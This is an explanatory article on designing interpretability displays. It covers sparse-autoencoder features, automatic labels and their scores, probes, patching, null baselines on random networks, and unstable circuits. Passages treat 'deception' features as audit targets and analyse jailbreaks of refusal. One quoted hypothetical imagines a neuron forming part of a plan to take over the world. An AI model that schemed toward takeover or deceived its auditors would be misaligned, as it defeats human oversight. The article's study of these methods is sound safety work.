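# Interface design for interpretability tools: showing where a finding comes from, how certain it is and what it does not establish

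## What an interpretability display shows and how it is produced

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. A trained language model is a very large collection of numbers without annotation. Interpretability tools measure the network's internal activity and present the measurements in a form people can read, such as a short label, a chart, a diagram of nodes and arrows, or a whole sentence. One such tool is Neuronpedia, an open-source website. Its *Introduction* says that visitors can look up 8.6 million individual neurons in ten models, change a model's output by adjusting its internals, and draw diagrams of the steps inside a model as it writes.

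Interface design for interpretability tools is partly ordinary design work on layout and speed. Designers also have to decide how much to show of the measurements, choices and guesses behind every finding, which is harder because most of this information does not fit next to the finding.

### One feature, from prompt to screen

A Neuronpedia page about GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, shows two labels for item 14,791 in a dictionary of the model's internal patterns: "words related to feelings of intense fear or anxiety" and "occurrences of the word 'panic' and related terms". The labels differ in meaning, since a sentence about a patient's dread before surgery fits the first better, while one about panic buying of petrol fits the second better.

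Producing those labels starts with a prompt, such as "The crowd began to panic". The software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in GPT-2 Small it has 768 entries. These numbers are measurements, and anyone who runs the same sentence through the same model gets the same ones, apart from rounding differences. But the tool's maker has already chosen the model, the layer and the point within the layer at which to take the reading. This page uses the numbers as they enter layer 7, so it omits whatever other layers do with the word "panic", and later stages can't recover it.

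Single entries of an activation are hard to read, on the usual view because a network stores more concepts than it has entries and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D adds up the matching dictionary items to approximate h. In the standard version, which Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises the average of

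‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the use of many items, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The dictionary in this example has 24,576 items, 32 for every entry in the activation. Each item is a feature: a direction in the space of activations, before anyone has made a claim about its meaning. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally bears on it, which is a good deal more than an SAE delivers by itself.)

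The tool measures the coefficient of feature 14,791 on the token "panic". The tool's maker, or whoever trained the SAE, chose the dictionary size, the value of λ and the training text. It is an inference, rarely spelled out in displays, that the network itself computes with something like these directions. The dictionary's reconstruction never quite equals the original activation, and displays usually omit the difference, although *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the size of this error among the method's main limitations.

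A coefficient on one word is not enough to show what the feature is about, so the tool runs the SAE over many passages and collects the places where the feature is strongest. This page used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The feature is active on 0.019% of tokens, or about 600 of 3.1 million if that figure refers to the same passages. The tool measures the strengths, but people chose the corpus, the passage length and the number of examples to display. A reader who looks only at the strongest passages misses weaker responses and any kind of text the corpus lacks. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* acknowledges that the strongest examples can mislead, which is why Neuronpedia lets visitors run a feature on their own text.

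The page also lists the words the feature pushes the model towards. The fragments "ulence" and "ulent" are near the top, followed by "disorder", "panic" and "hyster". The tool calculates this list rather than measuring it in an experiment. It multiplies the feature's direction by the table the network uses to convert its final numbers into words. Sharkey and colleagues point out that such a calculation captures only the feature's direct effect on the output and leaves out whatever the later layers do with the feature.

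The tool then produces a label by passing some of the passages to a language model and asking for a short phrase that covers them, a procedure that OpenAI introduced for single neurons in 2023. The designer decides how much text the labelling model gets. The protocol in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took the twenty strongest fragments of 64 tokens and passed on five of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, pass on forty passages of 32 tokens. The method behind Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* labels supplies 24 tokens around each peak plus the ten words that the feature most promotes. The choice of passages also affects the label. According to Paulo and colleagues, using only the strongest passages tends to produce a crisp label that fits only them, while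 sampling evenly across all strengths can produce one too broad to be useful.

A label is a guess based on a few hundred to a little over a thousand tokens of text, not a measurement. It leaves out the passages that don't fit and any sign that another phrase would have fitted as well. The two labels for feature 14,791 came from the same method with different labelling models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and a user has since added the feature to a list called "layer 7 - fear". A post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, explains that labels exist so that people can grasp a feature quickly without reading its passages. The post also acknowledges that the method gets the label wrong in many cases.

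A tool checks a label by giving it to a language model and testing how well that model can then predict where the feature is active. In simulation scoring, the original technique, the scoring model predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths. Detection is easier because the scoring model only has to predict whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the tool marks particular tokens and asks the scoring model whether the marks are right. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score uses this method, with active passages from across the range of strengths and, for contrast, inactive passages with random tokens marked. These methods all test when a feature is active. To test what it does, Paulo and colleagues add intervention scoring, in which they alter the feature while the model being studied writes and measure whether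 the resulting text makes the label easier to guess.

Researchers measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity, but they choose the type of test, the scoring model and the sample. The 2023 protocol scored each label on ten fragments, 640 tokens in total, and half of the fragments were chosen because the feature was strongly active in them. Two labels can get similar scores even if one misses an entire kind of context and the other is only slightly too broad.

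Last, the tool draws a bar, a shaded word, or a node with the label beside it. Someone has chosen the colour scale, the number of decimals, and which label to print when there is room for only one. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, shows the label at the top left of the page, where English readers start. Only some labels come with a score. The page for feature 14,791 includes a fair amount of provenance, meaning the record of how a finding was produced: model, layer, dictionary, corpus, and labelling model. A diagram with fifty nodes has no room for these details, so a reader may see only the word "panic".

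### Probes, patching, steering and graphs

SAE features are one of several sources of interpretability displays. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods into those that observe a network and those that alter it. The division matters for design because correlation, intervention and a test of what would have happened in a particular case support claims of different strength.

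A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations without changing them. They train it on labeled examples, such as statements marked true or false, and the display then shows something like "false statement: 0.93". A successful probe establishes that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A probe can also detect only properties that somebody thought to look for.

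Activation patching alters the network. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from the other, and records how the output changes:

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the prompts are "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If swapping one activation moves the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries something on which the two answers depend. The experiment is blind to whatever the two prompts share, for instance that the answer should be a city.

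Steering also alters the network. A researcher adds a direction to the model's activations and observes what the model then writes. If adding the "panic" direction fills a story with frightened people, the direction can produce that effect at that strength. This does not show whether the model relies on the direction when it is not being steered.

An attribution graph is a diagram of estimated influences between features on one prompt. Circuit Tracer, the method that Barez and colleagues describe in most detail, first builds a stand-in for the model by replacing some of its components with sparse approximations. Each feature that is active on the prompt becomes a node. The weight of an arrow is the strength of the source feature multiplied by how much of what it writes into the network reaches the input of the target feature, with the network's attention patterns held fixed. The full graph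 is too large to read, so the tool prunes it. An arrow that remains after pruning is an estimate about the stand-in, and the names of the two nodes it connects are guesses, but it looks just like an arrow in a wiring diagram. Researchers still have to intervene on the original model to find out whether it works that way.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can read naturally and fit every example on the page while describing something the network does not do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual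 reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They argue that users' performance cannot measure it either, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Interface designers usually evaluate a display by testing whether it helps people, which can show that the display is useful but is not evidence that it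 is faithful.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs it will not match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Even that is hard to answer, because nobody observes a model's decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and can give different results from task to task. The problem extends to natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls a description such as "the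 model deciding to soften bad news" highly plausible and possibly unfaithful.

### Three ways to misread a display

One mistake is to take a number as more certain than it is. If a label has a fuzzing score of 85 out of 100, a particular language model, given the label as a clue, did that well on a particular sample. The score is not the probability that the label is right. If half of the test passages are genuine and the score counts correct answers, blind guessing scores about 50. Another sample or scoring model could change the score, and readers can't tell from "85" alone by how much.

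A reader can interpret the numbers correctly and still mistake a correlation for a mechanism. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes between two claims a label might make: that the unit is active on all and only the text that refers to a concept, or that it plays a causal part in how the network handles the concept. The label "panic" could mean either. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the post that introduced automatic labels, states that its explanations describe a correlation and do not cover the neuron's downstream effects. Its example is a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. The label "active on full stops" is correct in both cases, and more data of the same kind would make the label more certain without showing which function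 the neuron has.

The remaining mistake is to treat a mechanism as a mental state. Neuronpedia has a page for a feature in Gemma 2, a Google model, with labels from three labelling models: "instances of deception and misinformation", "Dishonesty, deception, or misrepresentation" and "lying, falsehoods, misrepresentation". The feature promotes words including "lied" and "concealing", along with fragments of code. If patching showed that this feature affects the model's answers, that would be evidence of a mechanism, but it would not show that the model intends to deceive anyone. A model needs some internal representation of deception even to summarise a crime novel. Public descriptions can encourage this mistake. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a page about the company's own interpretability tools, describes a feature as a detector that responds to a specific concept, and in the same paragraph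 refers to understanding "the AI's thought process".

These mistakes need different remedies. An error bar on the score helps with false certainty but doesn't help a reader who has mistaken correlation for mechanism. A patching result would help that reader, but it might well reinforce the belief of someone who already thinks the model is scheming.

### Who reads these displays

The consequences of a mistake depend on who makes it. A researcher reads a feature page to decide what to test next. For this purpose the label is a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues say all such descriptions should start out that way. A wrong label may waste no more than a few days. The researcher can also return to the earlier stages that produced the label, read passages that activate the feature more weakly, try new text or run a patching experiment. The display therefore needs to give this reader access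 to those stages.

An auditor examines a model on behalf of a developer, a regulator or the public, and decides whether to raise an alarm or let the model pass. Correlational evidence can be enough to raise an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a method which flags both features that recognise deception and features that cause it can still help to catch the dangerous kind, though with some false alarms. But an inactive "deception" feature is weak grounds for passing a model if the dictionary missed the relevant pattern or the label was wrong, so before passing a model the auditor has to know what the tool could have missed.

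The product user sees an interpretability display beside an answer, perhaps as a coloured bar next to medical or legal advice, and has to decide whether to act on the answer. This user is in the position of Jacovi and Goldberg's judge. The user cannot rerun anything and has probably never heard of an SAE. The researcher's page would not help much, because "layer 7, 24,576 features" does not indicate whether the advice is sound. The user needs to know whether the bar is related to the correctness of this answer, and for many displays nobody has measured that.

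## Tests of the methods on random networks, repeated runs and rival explanations

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

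*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks. A dead salmon here is a case in which a researcher runs a full analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question and gets an explanation anyway. The researchers used BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each marked positive or negative, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then split the activations at each layer into principal components, the directions along which the sentences differ most, and tested each component for correlation with sentiment. Some components came out "significant" at p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

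A standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy is real. Even a random network turns the same word into nearly the same numbers each time, so the probe can distinguish "wonderful" from "dreadful" and learn which words go with praise. The probe learns this association from its own training, so it is a mistake to attribute it to the network.

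The remedy is a null baseline, the result that the same method gives on a network without the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets this up as a test. Train the probe on the real network and on B random ones, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

One test used 1,000 review sentences to compare probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. None beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically reliable amount, though the gap grew in the later layers. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model did better than those on the random copies.

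The trained network does sometimes beat the randomised one. The researchers also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. They kept the learned table that turns tokens into numbers (the embeddings) and randomised the layers above it. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. So the network's layers do build up some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing suggests. Because the embeddings were kept, this test measures only what training the layers adds. Measuring the effect of training as a whole would require randomising the embeddings too.

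### A probe with invented numbers

Suppose a tool's maker trains a probe to separate true statements from false ones and tests it on 400 new statements, half of them false. The probe gets 300 right, so the page shows "75%". (All the numbers here are invented.) Another 400 statements would have given a slightly different figure, and a bootstrap estimates how different. The maker draws 400 statements at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The maker computes the probe's accuracy on this set and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 71% to 79%. This interval covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test statements. To include variation from the choice of training data, the maker would also have to retrain the probe on resampled training data.

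Next the maker trains the same kind of probe on a random network with the same architecture. This probe gets 272 of the 400 right, or 68%. The original probe beats coin-flipping by 25 points, but the new one beats it by 18 using a network that has learned nothing. The page should give the most prominent place to the 7-point difference between the two probes.

The maker finds an interval for that difference by resampling the statements and comparing both probes on each resample. If the trained network's probe gets 78 statements right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens for 50, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 12.5 points. This comes close to zero, so the result is less secure than the interval around 75% suggested. A single random network might also be unusually good or bad, so the maker tries 19 more, which score between 63% and 71%. None of the 20 reaches 75%, so the formula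 gives p = 1/21, just under 0.05.

The salmon's problem also arises when the maker searches for features instead of training a probe. The GPT-2 Small dictionary from the "panic" example has 24,576 features. If the maker tests each one for a correlation with false statements at the 5% level, and none is related to falsehood, about 1,229 will pass by chance. If instead 300 features are related to falsehood and the test catches 80% of them, the resulting list will contain 240 genuine features and about 1,214 spurious ones, so about one entry in six will be genuine.

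The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.000002. It makes even one false entry in the list unlikely but misses weaker features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false entries. With twenty random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is too large for testing features one at a time at these thresholds. A check that takes less computation is to shuffle the true and false marks, repeat the entire search many times, and record the best score from each search. A feature that scores higher than nearly all of those best scores is unlikely to have done so just because many features were searched.

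The page has to state how many features the search covered, whichever method the maker uses. A p-value of 0.001 is decent evidence for a feature picked in advance, but in a search of 24,576 unrelated features, about 25 would reach that level by chance.

### What an error bar can express

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can fail:

- *Estimation error* is variation that comes from a limited sample, a random seed or an arbitrary setting. It includes the failure to correct for many tests.
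- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, for instance because the researcher looked for a single direction and the network uses something more complicated.
- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between quantity and claim* means that the researcher measured one thing and made a claim about another, as when a probe can read sentiment from the activations and the write-up says that the network computes sentiment.

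An error bar can express only estimation error. In the invented example, using 40,000 test statements instead of 400 would shrink the interval around 75% to less than half a point on either side, but most of the 75% would still come from a source that a random network also has. Even for estimation error, the bar covers only the kinds of variation that somebody tried, so an interval from resampling the test statements leaves out variation between random seeds.

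The interface should show different information for each of the other failures. For misspecification, it should show the error that remains after fitting the best available explanation, such as the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. For non-identifiability, it should list the explanations that fit. For a mismatch, it should show a null baseline beside the score or state the claim more modestly.

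### SAE features in random transformers

Readers can easily take a label's high score as a sign that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions they compared were the trained model, one with all weights random, one with all weights random except the embeddings, and the model before training. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each occurrence of a token with new random noise. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model predicts whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

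In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations followed a broadly similar pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the overlap seems to increase with model size, at least in this model family.

The features in the trained and random models differed in a way that the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, and many features responded to only one token or a handful. Such a feature scores well because a label like "the word 'panic'" is easy to write and confirm. Heap and colleagues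 add that SAEs may well capture learned structure in trained models, but that the average score doesn't show whether they do. A feature page could partly fix this by showing how many different tokens activate the feature, which takes little extra work because the tool already has the passages.

### Circuits from resampled data

When researchers draw diagrams of a network's steps, a slightly different set of prompts can produce a different diagram. Such a diagram shows a circuit, which is a set of connections between components, called edges, that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The models had three simple tasks: working out which person in a story receives something, matching a verb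 to its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

One study first computed the exact effect of patching single edges in GPT-2 Small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so an edge that matters a lot for one sentence may matter much less for another. Exact patching is too slow for larger models, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. With edge attribution patching, a popular estimate of this kind, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

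Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran the full circuit search on each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. On average, the circuits' output differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. Circuits were more similar when the prompts were newly drawn from the same source (average index 0.790) or paraphrased (0.799).

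The researcher's settings could matter even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The index between them was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges out of 35. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Someone who saw only one diagram and its error rate would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

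Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples before anyone reports it as stable. This single number calls for some caution because the three tasks are narrow and the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core gets a low value if its other edges vary. A display could be more informative if it weighted each edge by how many of the 100 circuits include it, so that readers could see any stable core.

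These experiments used circuits made of the model's own components, whereas Circuit Tracer produces attribution graphs of SAE-like features, so the figures don't carry over to its graphs. The concern still applies to some extent, because when an attribution graph is pruned, a small difference in score can also determine whether an arrow appears.

### When several explanations fit

Unstable circuits might result from too little data. Méloux and colleagues note that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. Non-identifiability persists even with unlimited data, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example of this.

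Suppose a network's input X is 0 or 1, two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a candidate circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to zero and checks whether the output still matches. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so do B alone and the full pair. More data won't distinguish these three circuits. A preference for small circuits eliminates the pair, which is the correct description of the network, and leaves A and B tied.

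In another experiment, the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0. The real network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B would output 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. Until someone finds them, the accurate caption is "A or B is enough for this output" rather than "A produces this output".

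Causal experiments can also create an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally. Researchers often patch one direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2023 work by Makelov and colleagues on an illusion in which such a patch changes the output by activating an alternative pathway.

Suppose one direction, u, varies with the concept under study but has no influence on the output. Another direction at right angles to it, w, influences the output but stays constant across ordinary prompts. A researcher who doesn't know this patches along the diagonal between them, (u + w)/√2. If two prompts differ by an amount d along u and not at all along w, the patch moves the activation by d/2 along u, which does nothing, and by d/2 along w, which changes the output. The network then appears to store the concept along the diagonal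 and use it. Patching along u and w separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch changes the output. The original result could have a very narrow error bar, because the diagonal patch changes the output every time.

### Features missing from the dictionary

An SAE can only describe an activation in terms of the features in its dictionary, so a small dictionary may leave out information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. Its method, SAE stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures how the smaller SAE's error in reconstructing activations changes. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered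 that information and the SAE now represents it twice.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted features by a rule of thumb. In GPT-2 Small, they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. They then moved in steps from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288, and at each step the new features improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller dictionaries had therefore missed some information entirely, not just described it coarsely. For an auditor, this means that a search for "deception" may return nothing only because the dictionary is too small.

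Training a larger SAE doesn't resolve this, because larger dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes in three colours. A small dictionary can describe them with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of these for a blue square. A larger dictionary can hold a feature for each of the nine combinations and uses only one. SAE training penalises the use of many features at once, so it favours the nine combined features. When Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the features of an existing one, it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

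Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and recommend trying several. A reader therefore shouldn't treat "24,576 features" on a Neuronpedia page as a count of the concepts in GPT-2 Small. A page could show whether a similar feature appears in dictionaries of other sizes.

### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

Some feature labels are wrong, and testing a few well-chosen words is enough to show this. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public tools to try to reproduce published work by Anthropic on features and steering. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and existing SAEs that provide about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

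The basic results held up. Feature 9463 at layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The unaltered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it answered with coffee when the researchers strengthened the feature.

Feature 30028 at layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", so it is active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Ronge and colleagues checked this by suppressing the feature while the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket" instead. Another feature, labelled as a reference to Morocco, responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".

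Other labels were wrong in less regular ways. A feature labelled "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A feature labelled as discussion of climate change is active on almost 97% of all tokens. Three features at different layers share the exact label "references to coffee" but behave differently.

Layer 18 alone has five features with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to match each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee, and recorded how strongly every feature responded to every list. The intended feature responded most strongly on only two of the five lists, so someone choosing among these features by label would be close to guessing.

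Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and didn't estimate how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who plans to use the method where safety depends on it. That seems fair for an auditor who relies on a particular label, but it doesn't help a researcher judge how far to trust labels in general. An ordinary score could also easily miss the coffin problem. People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so a random sample of passages that activate the feature may contain no coffins, and the label would pass. A Neuronpedia visitor could expose the error in seconds by typing in a sentence about coffins, but only if they thought to try one.

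### A new label for the cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers used this neuron as a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. It helped persuade the field that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same units, which is the main reason for using SAEs. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs for this reason and found that they could split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

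Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop the older view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, he describes going back to the familiar grid of cat and car pictures and asking what single thing they might have in common. Within seconds, he concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces long passages from the essay.

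The new label makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old label was accurate about the pictures people had looked at, but it was a hypothesis, and a better one replaced it without any change in the network or its activations. An SAE can split such neurons, but that doesn't show which reading is right, because a dictionary that combines colours and shapes into "blue square" might equally well split a V-shape detector into a cat feature and a car feature.

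Cammarata argues more broadly that labels mostly fail because of poor tools and hasty explanations, and that careful work produces sound labels. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking strings in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. It looked like an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. He also estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each good label narrows the plausible functions of neighbouring neurons.

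Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of the dispute is about how to count meanings, since Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings.

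Nanda also questions whether labels are complete. A label may be right about some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. In a far-fetched example from the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Feature pages have this limitation because they describe one item at a time and so can't show what several items do together.

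An error bar would capture little of the uncertainty in Cammarata's figures for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. In 2023 he and his colleagues could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. thezvi warns against reading the change in such figures as a like-for-like improvement. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is about four percentage points either way. A stricter rule for what counts as one meaning could change the estimate much more, even if every activation stayed the same.

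## Audits of how strongly published findings are worded

A probe that does much better on a trained network than on any random copy is detecting something the network learned in training. That is a weaker finding than "the model encodes truth at layer 12." Two papers from 2026 compared the wording of published interpretability findings with the evidence behind them. The results matter to designers because tool captions often repeat the language used in the research.

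### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a ladder of evidence from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

At the first level, association, the researcher only observes. The researcher records activations h on many prompts, notes whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied, and checks whether the activations help to predict refusal:

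p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

When a classifier can read refusal from a layer's activations, the result supports the statement "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal". Earlier layers might carry some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal.

At the second level, intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and compares the rate of refusal with the usual rate:

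p(y | do(h := h̃)) against p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. Patching, steering and ablation (switching a component off) all impose values in this way. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways might have the same effect. Nor does it show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

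The third level, counterfactual, concerns a single event. For example, if a model complied with jailbreak prompt x₀, the question is whether it would have refused had the activation been different. The answer supports a claim about that one run, not about other prompts.

Evidence from one level does not support a claim at the level above, but the boundary between the second level (interventions) and the third (counterfactuals) is less clear than the ladder makes it look. Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the background conditions behind the observed run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching performs only the middle step, so most "counterfactual" claims in the field are really claims about interventions. But their codebook places patching on a single prompt at the third level,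 and they list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. If a network computes the same thing every time it runs on a prompt, rerunning that prompt with one activation changed seems to directly answer a counterfactual question about that activation. A claim about a concept is harder to support, because changing one activation can alter several concepts at once.

Counterfactual tests can also miss a cause when several causes are each sufficient to produce the effect (Mueller, 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*). In the two-unit network described earlier, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, switching off one unit alone leaves the output unchanged. Someone who wrote a caption from this test would conclude that neither unit mattered.

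### 186 claims from 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues used the ladder to audit 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, not at random. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each paper, extracted 186 claims and gave each claim two levels, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method. The codebook lists typical wording for each level. "Predicts" and "activates on" are associational, "causally affects" and "is sufficient for" are interventional, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are at the third level.

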